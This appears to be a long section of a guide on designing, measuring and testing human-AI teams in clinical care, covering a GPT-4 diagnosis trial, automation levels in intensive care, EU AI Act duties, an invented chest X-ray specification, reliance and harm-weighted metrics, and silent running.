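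The AI was GPT-4, which the researchers had adapted using only written instructions. In the AI-first arm, 27 physicians entered the case and read the AI's analysis before answering. In the AI-second arm, 43 physicians answered first, using ordinary resources such as PubMed and Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, which produced its own analysis and a table of agreements, disagreements and criticisms. After reading this output, they kept or revised their answers.

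| Condition | Average score | Cases graded |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources (first answers in the AI-second arm) | 75% | 146 |
| AI second, after revision | 82% | 146 |
| AI first | 85% | 108 |
| AI alone | 87% | 30 |

Everett and colleagues' abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, close to the median of 89.5%. Neither arm differed significantly from the AI alone, so the trial showed augmentation but not full complementarity.

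The two orders did not differ significantly either. AI first scored 3.0 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so a modest advantage for either order could easily have gone undetected. The AI-first arm did score 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the score that matters most for treatment.

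The study had no separate group without AI. The 75% comes from physicians who knew they would get a second chance and may have tried less hard the first time. Physicians using ordinary resources had a median score of 74% on the same cases in the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which makes this less of a concern. The gain from 75% to 82% is harder to interpret because some of it could come from looking at the case again.

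Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design for the improvement over the earlier trial, in which an ordinary chatbot did not help physicians. But 32% of the earlier participants were first-time users of generative AI, compared with only 8% of theirs, so experience may explain part of the improvement. They call the study exploratory, and its participants were volunteers who received every relevant fact in writing.

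#### How each partner can pull the other

A clinician who reads the AI's answer first may anchor on it, shifting their later judgement towards that answer. The AI can also anchor on the clinician's answer. In the 58 cases mentioned earlier, which came from this trial, the model repeated more of the clinician's diagnoses when it answered second. Its list of next steps included all of the clinician's suggestions in 52% of cases when it answered second and 24% when it answered first. The model sometimes anchored even when instructed to disregard the clinician's input.

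A hospital can avoid much of that problem without changing the order in which the clinician works. The software can analyse the case before it receives the clinician's answer and hide its analysis until the clinician has committed to a view. This would give two opinions formed separately, which is the purpose of a second opinion, but Everett's group did not test this version.

The software also has to enforce the order, because doctors on a busy ward will take more shortcuts than the physicians in the study did. Six of the 43 physicians in the AI-second arm did not follow the steps for every case, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers, even with a facilitator on hand throughout the session.

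#### What should decide the order

In Everett's trial, the AI alone scored 12 points higher than the physicians using ordinary resources. When the AI is that much better, anything that draws clinicians towards its answers will tend to raise their average score, even if they also accept more of its mistakes.

In an invented example, a clinician and an AI disagree on 140 of 1,000 cases, and the AI is right on 100 of these and the clinician on 40. Clinicians who answer before seeing the AI's answer later adopt it in 60 of the 100 cases where it is right and 8 of the 40 where it is wrong, a net gain of 52 correct cases. Clinicians who see the AI's answer first adopt it in 80 of the 100 and 20 of the 40, a net gain of 60. Showing the AI's answer first therefore gives more correct cases overall, but it adds 12 new errors while correcting 20 more. If a new error does more than about 1.7 times as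 much harm as an uncorrected one (20 divided by 12), the clinician should answer first.

Everett and colleagues could count such changes only in the AI-second arm, where scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The AI-first arm had no earlier answers to compare with. A hospital that shows the AI's answer first will likewise not know what its clinicians would have decided alone, or how often the software led them away from a correct answer. Having clinicians answer first creates a running record of their unaided performance, which is a strong practical reason to do it for at least a sample of cases.

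AI-second cases took longer, averaging 688 seconds against 631 for AI-first cases, but the difference could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded the six physicians who had not followed the steps, the gap widened to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. An extra minute and a half per case is practical in a clinic for complex diagnoses but not in a screening unit that reads hundreds of images a day.

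For most diagnostic decisions that can wait a few minutes, the better default is for clinicians to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's output, particularly where trainees are learning the task or a convincing AI error would be hard to reverse. Showing the output at once makes more sense when the work is mainly a search for small findings, when the AI has clearly outperformed its users in local tests, or when delay is dangerous. Software that sorts a queue has to go first because its purpose is to order cases before anyone has looked at them.

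### Setting the level of automation task by task

Order matters only where a person and an AI both work on the same case. Hospitals also have to decide how much of each task to hand over. Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024), in *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, show how to do this one task at a time. Bienefeld observed 30 morning shifts in intensive care, and the researchers divided the work into six core tasks. In a Delphi survey, a method in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and then answer again, data scientists chose one of four levels for each task:

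1. AI cannot significantly improve on human performance.
2. AI helps people, who are always needed.
3. AI could do the task alone, but human input makes it more reliable.
4. AI does the task without human input, and people step in only to fix problems.

They also said whether AI should do the task at all, whatever it was technically able to do. The survey had three rounds.

| Task | Level chosen | Agreement in the last round | Said AI should be used |
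|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring patient data | 4 | 72.7% | 92% |
| Documenting clinical information | 3 | 90.1% | 100% |
| Analysing medical data | 3 | 100% | 92% |
| Prescribing medication or treatment | 2 | 90.1% | 92% |
| Making diagnostic decisions | 2 | 90.1% | 53% |
| Interacting with patients | 1 | 90.1% | 0% |

All 19 panel members were data scientists, so no clinicians voted. Bienefeld and colleagues interviewed 25 physicians and 36 nurses separately and found their views broadly similar to the panel's, except on diagnosis. Nearly half of the data scientists opposed using AI for diagnosis, partly because of bias and partly because they thought it would threaten doctors' sense of their role. The clinicians all favoured it, provided they kept the final decision, and none worried about status. They were more afraid that software would treat every patient as a statistical average.

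Bienefeld and colleagues equate one expert with 9.1% and two with 18.2%, so their percentages seem to be based on 11 respondents, not 19. If so, the agreement on fully automated monitoring came from eight people. It passed the researchers' 70% threshold only in the last round, after the dissenters had seen that they were in a minority. The experts were forecasting what AI could eventually do, before much of the recent progress in generative AI.

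The reasoning behind the choice of level is more useful than the votes. Bienefeld and colleagues ask how reliable the AI is, whether clinicians can interpret and predict what it does, whether they can control it, and who is accountable. Level 4 suits an AI that is almost perfectly reliable and raises no ethical objection. If the AI is less reliable but clinicians can interpret and control it, they recommend level 2 or 3. If it is neither reliable nor interpretable and clinicians would still be blamed, the hospital should stay at level 1 or not use it.

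Partial automation can be the worst choice for monitoring. One nurse said that current systems create "double effort" because staff have to watch both the patient and the software. People are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, as Bainbridge argued, so nominally requiring a nurse to check every output may add work without adding safety. But full automation removes the person most likely to notice a silent failure, so a hospital that chooses level 4 has to write down who checks the system from outside, how often, and against what. One data scientist on the panel defended automated monitoring on the ground that patients would not die if it sometimes failed, but that claim needs to be tested in intensive care before anyone relies on it there.

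A product that combines several tasks can span more than one level, so each function needs its own entry. For example, an AI that listens to a consultation, drafts the note and proposes a prescription does some work that the panel placed at level 3 and some that it placed at level 2. A single entry for the whole product would either slow down the drafting or let the prescribing through too easily.

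### Who answers for the result

Accountability came up in 27 of the 140 studies reviewed by Strong and colleagues, and 13 papers held that the clinician remains responsible. Two pointed out that suppliers, developers and workflow designers increasingly influence the decision too. Strong and colleagues describe the result as a mismatch between responsibility and control. A radiologist may be accountable for every scan on a list without having chosen the order of the list, the threshold at which the software flags a scan, or the date of the software's last update.

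Bienefeld and colleagues propose tying accountability to control. Clinicians who are accountable must be able to interpret the output and control the system, and where they cannot, legal responsibility should move to someone else, such as the supplier. That proposal is for lawmakers, but a hospital can record in its specification who controls what. The head of imaging might control the threshold, the supplier and the information technology department might control updates, and the doctor might control the decision about the patient. When something goes wrong, investigators can then look beyond the last person who clicked "accept". They will also need a log of what the AI displayed and when, but only six of the 140 studies proposed one in any form.

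The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has published guiding principles for devices that use machine learning. According to Strong and colleagues, the seventh concerns the performance of the human-AI team. This supports asking a supplier how clinicians perform when using the product, as well as how accurate the software is on its own. However, the principles are not binding and do not settle who is liable.

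#### The European rules after the 2026 amendment

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is more specific. It calls the organisation that develops an AI system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer, here usually the hospital. Three of its articles are directly relevant to a team specification.

Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, now requires them to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that employers no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the duty as an obligation of means, so a hospital must still make a real effort but does not have to prove the result.

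Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can monitor them effectively and intervene. Overseers should be able to keep automation bias in mind, and they must be able to disregard the output and halt the system.

Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, list the duties that Article 26 places on healthcare facilities. These include following the provider's instructions, using representative input data, monitoring the system and keeping logs. Hospitals must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. This is stricter than Article 4, which sets a general literacy duty that a hospital may meet with a course for everyone. Under Article 26, the person named as overseer must be competent and have the power to act. A junior doctor who needs a manager's permission to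 switch off a faulty tool does not meet this requirement.

The high-risk duties do not yet apply to most AI in medical devices. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI embedded as a safety component in regulated products, including medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same date, citing the Act's new Article 113. Dennstädt and colleagues wrote before the amendment became law and give August 2026, so hospitals that planned around that date should correct their timetables. Cooley's overview lists no changes to Articles 14 or 26, but a hospital's lawyers should work from the amended text itself.

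The rules apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately in Annex III. Dennstädt and colleagues cite that annex when they class patient triage algorithms as high-risk. The date is therefore less clear for software that both reads images and sorts emergency patients, and a hospital using it should ask the provider which date it is working to. Cooley explains that if a model is lawfully on the market before the deadline, further units can still be sold without the new obligations until its design changes significantly.

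The framework could also change again before 2028. *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026), from the industry trade association MedTech Europe, notes that medical technologies remain subject to both the AI Act and the medical device regulations. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) describes a European Commission proposal to make the device regulations the main framework. Whatever date the Act sets, a hospital needs a competent person with the authority to stop a faulty AI tool from the first day it uses the tool.

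### An invented specification for a chest X-ray tool

The hospital, software and numbers in the following one-page example are invented, and a real department would need to set its own numbers. The software looks for pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung and can kill quickly if pressure builds up.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether an adult's chest X-ray shows a pneumothorax, before the patient leaves the emergency department |
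| Endpoint | Share of pneumothoraces that the treating doctor identified before the patient left, checked against the radiologist's final report and any later scan |
| Order | The emergency doctor views the image and records "yes", "no" or "unsure". The viewer then shows the AI's result, which the software produced without access to the doctor's answer |
| Exception to the order | If the AI flags an image that nobody has opened within 10 minutes, the system pages the doctor and the nurse in charge |
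| Who decides | The emergency doctor decides on immediate treatment. The radiologist writes the final report |
| Allowed without approval | Move a flagged image to the top of the radiologist's queue, and send the page described above |
| Not allowed | Remove an image from the queue, write in the patient's record, order tests or mark a patient as ready to leave |
| Operating limits | Patients aged 18 or over, upright frontal images, the department's two fixed X-ray machines, software version 3.2. Excluded: patients with a chest drain or previous lung surgery. Outside these limits the viewer shows "AI not used" |
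| Doctor "no" or "unsure", AI flag | The doctor looks again. If the answer is still not "yes", the on-call radiologist reads the image within 30 minutes and the patient stays until then |
| Doctor "yes", no AI flag | The doctor acts on their own reading. The absence of a flag is never a reason to delay treatment |
| Unstable patient | The doctor treats on clinical signs and waits for neither the AI nor the radiologist |
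| Who may stop it | Any doctor, for one patient, without giving a reason. The senior emergency doctor or duty radiologist on shift, for the department. The medical director, for the hospital |
| Who answers for what | Emergency doctor: the treatment decision. Head of imaging: the threshold, queue rules and monitoring. Supplier: performance within the stated limits and notice of every update |
| Records | The doctor's first answer, the AI's result, the final decision, the times and the software version |
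| Review | Before any software update, after any serious incident, and at least every six months |

The doctor goes first because an emergency doctor usually has to recognise a pneumothorax without help, and recording an answer takes only seconds. The page after 10 minutes deliberately breaks that order because, when an image is still unopened, delay is more dangerous than anchoring. The log should mark these cases so that nobody later counts the doctor's answer as unaided.

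Chest drains are on the list of exclusions because a drain often means that a pneumothorax has already been found and treated. Software trained on such images can learn to recognise the drain instead of the collapsed lung, and its accuracy then looks better than it is on the untreated patients who need it most. The hospital also has to decide who will check for a drain. In this example, the radiographer who takes the image would tick a box, so the radiographer needs training and belongs on the team list.

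Before signing the page, the department should work out how much extra work the rule on disagreement will create. For example, if it takes 100 eligible X-rays a day, two of which show a pneumothorax, an AI with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity will raise about seven flags a day, five of them false. If the doctors correctly reject all five, the on-call radiologist will get five extra requests, each with a 30-minute limit and a patient occupying a bed. That may be acceptable if there is a radiologist in the building. If one radiologist covers four hospitals overnight, staff will probably start clearing flags without calling anyone, despite the written rule. The department would then have to raise the threshold and accept more missed cases, pay for more cover, or restrict the tool to the hours when someone can answer.

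## Choosing measures of team performance and calculating them

The specification for the chest X-ray tool requires the department to log the doctor's first answer, the AI's result and the final decision for every case. If the department later establishes which answer was correct, for example from a follow-up scan or an expert panel, it can calculate from these three entries how well the team performed and how well the doctor used the AI's advice.

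### Four formulas

Accuracy is the share of cases answered correctly. Two formulas compare the team's accuracy with that of its members:

- Gain over the clinician = team accuracy − the clinician's unaided accuracy
- Gain over the better partner = team accuracy − the clinician's unaided accuracy or the AI's accuracy, whichever is higher

A positive gain over the clinician is augmentation. A positive gain over the better partner is full complementarity, which teams seldom reach.

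Neither formula explains why a team did well or badly. For that, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates, which they call relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance:

- Rate of accepting right advice after an initial error (relative AI reliance) = cases where the clinician was wrong at first, the AI was right and the final answer was right ÷ all cases where the clinician was wrong at first and the AI was right
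- Rate of keeping a right answer against wrong advice (relative self-reliance) = cases where the clinician was right at first, the AI was wrong and the final answer was right ÷ all cases where the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong

Both rates run from 0 to 1. They leave out cases in which the clinician and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whom the clinician relied on in those cases. Schemmer and colleagues do not expect any real team to score 1 on both, since some AI errors follow no pattern a person could learn to spot. They count a team as relying appropriately only if it outperforms each partner working alone, so a clinician can handle most advice well and still not meet this standard.

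### A worked example with 1,000 cases

Suppose a clinician judges 1,000 cases, sees the AI's answer to each and may then change their mind. The numbers are invented.

| Who was right at first | Cases | What the clinician did next | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 740 | Kept the answer | 740 |
| Only the AI | 160 | Adopted the AI's answer in 120 | 120 |
| Only the clinician | 60 | Adopted the AI's answer in 30 | 30 |
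| Neither | 40 | Kept the answer | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 890 |

Alone, the clinician is right in 800 cases (740 + 60) and the AI in 900 (740 + 160). The team is right in 890, which is 9 percentage points better than the clinician alone and 1 point worse than the AI alone. The clinician accepts correct advice after an initial error in 120 of 160 cases (75%) and keeps a correct answer despite wrong advice in 30 of 60 (50%).

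A clinician choosing between the two answers could be right in at most 960 cases, because neither partner had the right answer in the other 40.

The team's score equals the clinician's 800, plus the switches to a right answer, minus the switches to a wrong one. With 30 wrong switches, the clinician needs more than 130 of the 160 possible right switches to beat the AI's 900, which means accepting right advice about 82% of the time. Alternatively, with 120 right switches, the team beats the AI if the clinician makes fewer than 20 wrong ones. Training could aim to increase right switches or reduce wrong ones, but the overall accuracy of 89% doesn't show which needs more attention.

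The ceiling depends on how much the partners' errors overlap. If the errors in this example were unrelated, we would expect both partners to be wrong in only 20 cases (20% of 10% of 1,000), and the ceiling would be 980. But a high ceiling helps only if there is a way to tell which answer to choose. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for the combined judgment to outperform both partners. The partners must make different errors, and their confidence must be calibrated, meaning they are right more often when they are more confident.

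In one test, neuroscientists and language models saw two summaries of a study, one real and one with altered results, and had to pick the real one. The models were slightly more accurate on average, yet adding a human to a team of models always improved its score. Without confidence ratings, the improvement was no longer reliable. In another task, recognising distorted pictures, confidence made no difference to the human-machine teams. A statistical formula combined the answers in both tasks, and a doctor might use the same information less well. A hospital could still ask clinicians to record their confidence with their first answer and check whether it predicts when they are right.

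With 1,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the team's gain over the clinician alone runs from about 6.7 to 11.3 points, so the AI clearly helped. The interval for the team's difference from the AI alone runs from about −2.6 to 0.6 points, so the team may not be worse than the AI. The 50% rate at which clinicians kept their right answers comes from only 60 cases and could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 63%. These intervals all assume that cases are independent, and they are too narrow if a few doctors supplied most of the cases. The more accurate the AI is, the longer a hospital must wait to collect enough wrong advice to measure how clinicians respond to it.

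### Which cases count as over-reliance

Published figures for over-reliance are hard to compare because researchers define it differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used the approach of Schemmer's group, and ten used an older one that ignores the person's first answer. Under the older approach, any wrong final answer that follows wrong advice counts as over-reliance, even if the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. The other two assessed whether the AI's influence on people was beneficial or harmful.

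The two definitions give very different rates in the 1,000-case example. The AI was wrong in 100 cases and the final answer was wrong in 70 of them, so the older definition gives an over-reliance rate of 70%. The clinician had started out right in 60 of those 100 cases and the AI misled them in 30, so the newer definition gives 50%. For under-reliance, the older definition gives 40 out of 900, or about 4%, and the newer one gives 40 out of 160, or 25%. A supplier could quote the 4% and a critic the 25% from the same data, so a hospital should ask for the counts behind any such percentage.

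The newer rates also require clinicians to give a first answer before they see the AI's output, so a department that normally shows the output immediately has to hide it at first for a random sample of cases. As in Everett's trial, clinicians who know they will get a second chance may give slightly worse first answers.

Any report should include both rates, because a change that improves one can worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations consisted of examples accepted correct advice more often than people who were shown which features had influenced the AI (99% confidence interval 0.3% to 32.9% higher). But the people who saw examples kept their own correct answers less often than people who saw no explanation (95% confidence interval 1.0% to 24.6% lower).

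An overall score for appropriate responses to AI advice can rise even when people get no better at correcting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate responses by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but participants corrected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The explanations seem to have made people slightly more likely to follow the AI in general, which raises the overall score whenever most of the advice is right.

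Most of this research is far from clinical work. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online workers. Schemmer's group tested their own rates on 199 online participants who tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which were selected so that the AI was wrong half the time. When participants were initially wrong and the AI was right, they accepted its advice in 30% of cases without explanations and 39% with them. When they were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 72% of cases without explanations and 69% with them. Only the first difference was statistically significant, and only barely. Neither group did significantly better with the AI than alone. The formulas apply equally well to doctors, but hospitals should not use these percentages as targets.

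### Doses and other continuous decisions

A dose can move part of the way towards the AI's suggestion, so counting switches loses information. Researchers use a measure called weight of advice instead:

- Weight of advice = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (AI's dose − first dose)

The weight of advice is 0 if a doctor ignores the AI's advice and 1 if the doctor adopts it completely. Suppose a doctor plans to give a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, at 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The AI suggests 0.20, and the doctor settles on 0.15. The doctor has moved 0.05 of the 0.10 between the original plan and the AI's suggestion, so the weight of advice is 0.05 ÷ 0.10, or 0.5.

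The formula is undefined when the AI suggests the dose the doctor already planned, and erratic when the two doses are very close. A score above 1 means the doctor went further than the AI suggested, and a negative score means the doctor moved the other way. Averages can also mislead, because a group in which half the doctors ignore the AI and half adopt its dose has the same average as one in which every doctor moves halfway to the AI's suggestion.

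Weight of advice also does not show whether the change was good. If experts would accept any dose from 0.08 to 0.12, the doctor in the example moved from a safe dose to an unsafe one. A hospital should therefore report the share of doses inside an acceptable range before and after the advice, and calculate weight of advice separately for safe and unsafe suggestions.

Scoring doses against an acceptable range makes more sense than using a single correct dose because doctors legitimately differ. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation in which some of the AI's suggestions were unsafe, physicians' first doses of fluid and vasopressor varied widely given identical information. They changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the AI's suggestion. This is evidence that the AI influenced them, but determining whether it helped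 would require counting the changes separately for safe and unsafe suggestions.

Where nobody records a first dose, researchers can compare prescriptions for the same patients with and without AI. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* did this with 86 intensive care doctors. Fluid prescriptions shifted by an average of 90 millilitres an hour with AI advice. A hospital cannot tell from the size of the shift, or from a switching rate, whether patients would have been better off. Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed used weight of advice, so there is little clinical experience with it.

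### Why agreement, overrides and stated trust mislead

The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI's, and the override rate is the share that do not. Both are popular because software can count them without anyone establishing the correct answer, but for the same reason they don't measure whether the final answers were correct.

We can compare the clinician in the worked example (B) with three others who face the same 1,000 cases. If each case is a yes-or-no question, a clinician and the AI give the same answer whenever both are wrong.

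| Clinician | Switches to a right answer | Switches to a wrong answer | Agreement rate | Override rate | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 93% | 7% | 850 |
| B | 120 | 30 | 93% | 7% | 890 |
| C | 135 | 15 | 93% | 7% | 920 |
| D, who always accepts | 160 | 60 | 100% | 0% | 900 |

A, B and C look identical on a dashboard that shows only agreement and overrides, but C makes 70 fewer errors than A. D is more accurate than B, but on the same dashboard D could look either perfectly cooperative or dangerously passive, depending on the manager's views. A falling override rate is also ambiguous, because the AI may have improved or the staff may have stopped checking.

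Trust questionnaires measure what people say about the AI, which can differ from how they use its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI tended to follow its advice more, but their answers explained only about 18% of the variation in what they did. Following advice is also different from using it well. In the hotel-review experiment, average trust was almost identical with and without explanations (4.4 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale), although people with explanations accepted correct advice more often.

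Trust scores can still help explain a result. If clinicians reject correct advice and also report low trust, the hospital has reason to investigate what went wrong. To do so, it needs to measure attitudes, actions and performance in the same people. Only five of the 45 studies in Jackson's review measured all three.

### Weighting errors by harm

Accuracy gives every error the same weight, although a missed collapsed lung can kill a patient and a false alarm may waste half an hour. A hospital can instead give each type of error a weight that reflects its harm, multiply the number of errors of each type by that weight, and add up the results.

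In the worked example, the team makes 110 errors and the AI alone makes 100. Suppose the team's errors are 10 missed cases and 100 false alarms, while the AI's are 20 missed cases and 80 false alarms. If a missed case does as much harm as 20 false alarms, the team's harm score is 300 (10 × 20 + 100) and the AI's is 480 (20 × 20 + 80), so the team does less harm even though it is less accurate.

The weights are value judgements, and clinicians differ in how many false alarms they would tolerate to avoid one missed case. A hospital should agree on the weights before it sees the results, preferably with patients involved, and report the weight at which the conclusion would change. Here the team does less harm than the AI as long as a missed case counts for more than two false alarms. Most people would give a missed collapsed lung more weight than that, so the choice of exactly 20 hardly matters.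 When a conclusion depends on whether the weight is 8 or 12, the hospital should say that the data do not settle the question.

### The framework of Gonzalez and colleagues

The formulas so far measure results, but a team can get good results while part of its work is close to failing. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, by Gonzalez and colleagues, offers a way to look for such weak points by dividing a team's work into three functions: reasoning (weighing evidence and making judgements), memory (storing knowledge and knowing who holds it) and attention (deciding what to look at and when). A fourth part, governance, sets the roles, decision rights and escalation paths that connect these functions.

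For each function, the framework compares what people and AI do well. An AI can search thousands of records without tiring, but it can retrieve something outdated and present it confidently. A nurse may forget a detail from last week's notes but know from experience that a patient "looks wrong". Gonzalez and colleagues recommend giving each partner the work that suits it and deciding in advance when a person must question the AI's output. They also want teams to evaluate how they work, including how they divide labour and balance workload, and their rate of recovery from errors.

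They do not provide formulas for these, so a hospital has to create its own. For reasoning, it could use the two reliance rates. For memory, it could take a sample of AI summaries and count how many of the facts staff can trace to the patient's record. For attention, it could measure how long staff take to open urgent alerts. For governance, it could count how many disagreements reached the person named in the specification within the time limit.

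The framework synthesises earlier research without new data, and Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from laboratories, small deployments and prototypes. They also set full complementarity as the goal, arguing that an organisation could otherwise use people or AI alone. When a clinician must make the final decision, augmentation is still the more useful test.

### A simulation of error thresholds in nursing

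Hospitals would also like to know how accurate an AI must be before a particular group of staff can use it safely. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, tried to answer this with a simulation. The model first estimates reliance, the probability that a nurse follows the AI:

- Reliance = 0.471 + 0.201A − 0.20E + 0.20C + 0.10AE + 0.10AC
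- Error rate = reliance × (1 − A)

A is the AI's accuracy from 0 to 1, E is the nurse's years of experience divided by ten, and C is the complexity of the task (0 for low, 0.5 for moderate and 1 for high). For a new nurse doing a highly complex task with an AI that is right 70% of the time, reliance is about 0.88, and the predicted error rate is 0.88 × 0.30, or 26%.

Tajima inverted the formula to find the lowest AI accuracy that would keep errors under a chosen limit. New nurses on highly complex tasks would need an AI with 89% accuracy to keep errors below 10%, while nurses with ten years' experience on simple tasks would need 81%. For a 20% limit, the figures are 78% and 54%. Tajima therefore argues against a single accuracy standard for all users and tasks.

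These numbers are much less certain than they look. Tajima estimated the first two numbers in the reliance formula from nine data points in three experiments and took the other four from theory. In those experiments, 3,502 online workers predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to meet again, and no nurses took part. Tajima calls the thresholds illustrative and trusts their order more than their exact values.

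The model also assumes that nurses who reject the AI's advice are always right. The error rate can then never exceed the AI's own, so an AI with 90% accuracy keeps errors to 10% or less no matter how nurses behave. The 89% threshold is therefore mostly a result of arithmetic. Tajima also ran a version in which nurses can be wrong when they override the AI. If experienced nurses on simple tasks were right in 70% or fewer of their overrides, they could not get errors below 10%, however accurate the AI was.

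Another problem is that the main model assumes people follow right and wrong advice equally often. Clinicians A, B and C all agreed with the AI in 93% of cases, so the model would predict an error rate of about 9% for each, but their actual rates were 15%, 11% and 8%. When Tajima assumed that nurses would catch half of the wrong advice they would otherwise have followed, the AI accuracy required to keep new nurses' errors on complex tasks below 20% fell from 78% to 52%. A hospital could use the simulation to start discussing how many errors it would tolerate for each task, but it should set its threshold with data from its own staff.

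### Recovery measures

All the measures so far describe a team whose AI is working as usual. Gonzalez and colleagues mention the rate of recovery from errors and a fallback to human-only work, but they do not define how to time a recovery. These five definitions are one workable set:

- Time to detection runs from the moment the AI's output becomes unreliable until a person or an alarm reports the problem.
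- Time to takeover runs from detection until staff have stopped using the output and the fallback is working.
- Cases affected before detection are all the cases for which the AI produced output between the start of the fault and its detection. The hospital should also count how many had wrong output, and how many ended in a wrong decision.
- Error rate during fallback is the number of wrong decisions divided by all decisions made while the fallback is in use.
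- Time to return to service runs from takeover until the AI is back in approved use.

Suppose the team from the worked example handles 50 cases a day. It normally makes errors in 11% of them, and its clinicians make errors in 20% without the AI. A faulty update raises the team's error rate to 30%. Staff notice after three days and 150 cases. The supplier takes another day, or 50 cases, to switch the software off. The clinicians then work without the AI for ten days, handling 500 cases.

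The fault causes about 38 extra errors (200 cases × 19 percentage points), and the fallback causes 45 (500 × 9). The fallback causes less than half as many extra errors per case, but it lasts longer, so its total is higher. Detecting the fault after one day instead of three would prevent 19 errors, and halving the fallback period would prevent about 22. However, if the hospital switched the AI back on before the supplier had fixed it, every 100 cases would bring 19 extra errors instead of 9. A short time to return to service is therefore a good result only if the AI works properly again.

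A 20% error rate in fallback may also be optimistic. The figure comes from clinicians' first answers on ordinary days, when the AI may still have sorted their queue or prepared the case. Their skills may also have faded.

Time to detection is the hardest to measure because nobody notices when a silent failure starts. Investigators have to work out the start time afterwards from logs, update records and a sample of old cases. The average excludes faults that nobody finds, so a hospital that rarely looks for faults could still report a short average. Hospitals should publish the number of faults they found alongside the average time, and say how they searched.

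### Measures for common clinical tasks

The reliance formulas need adapting where there is no single right answer. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly developed these measures for tasks in which people accept or reject a suggestion, and that text from generative AI may need different ones. For AI-drafted notes, a hospital can have reviewers mark the errors in a sample of drafts and count how many the clinician corrected before signing. It should also count errors the clinician introduced.

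Workload needs its own column because a tool can improve accuracy by making staff do more checking. Patient outcomes also have a column, but outcomes such as deaths are usually too rare, and depend on too many other things, for a hospital to use them to judge a tool in one department over a few months, so it will mostly rely on the other columns in the short term. The recovery measures apply to every row.

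| Clinical task | Performance | Use of the AI's advice | Workload | Patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding disease on images | Sensitivity and specificity of the clinician, the AI and the team | Right findings accepted after a miss, and right readings kept against wrong marks | Reading time, extra reviews per 100 images | Disease found late, unnecessary procedures |
| Responding to alerts about deterioration | Share of deteriorating patients treated in time | Share of true alerts acted on, share of false alerts that led to treatment | Interruptions per shift, workload questionnaire | Cardiac arrests, unplanned intensive care, deaths |
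| Making a diagnosis | Correct diagnosis and next steps, weighted by harm | Both reliance rates | Minutes per case | Delayed or wrong treatment |
| Choosing a dose | Share of doses within the acceptable range | Weight of advice, separately for safe and unsafe suggestions | Time per prescription | Harm from too much or too little of the drug |
| Drafting notes | Serious errors per signed note | Share of draft errors that the clinician corrected | Editing time, including after hours, and workload questionnaire | Harm traced to wrong or missing entries |
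| Sorting a queue | Time until someone reads an urgent case, longest wait for any case | Share of wrongly ranked urgent cases that staff moved up | Cases waiting per clinician | Harm while waiting |

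## Testing the team before and after it enters routine care

A hospital can test a human-AI team in five ways, each bringing the tool closer to patients than the last. It can run the AI during normal care without showing clinicians its output, ask clinicians to read stored cases with and without the AI, simulate cases with planted AI errors, compare whole workflows in a randomised trial, and follow results in routine use. Few products go through all five. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) cites an analysis of 521 FDA-authorised AI devices, of which 148 had prospective validation and only 22 had been tested in a randomised trial.

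### Silent running

In silent running, the AI processes real patients' data and logs its output without showing it to clinicians. This shows whether the software works with the hospital's own equipment, how many alerts it would raise, and how accurate it is on local patients. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a silent run of Google's mammography AI on 9,266 cases at 12 sites in the UK's National Health Service. The new data differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold for flagging a woman needed resetting. If the AI had gone live without the silent run, it would probably have flagged too many or too few women.

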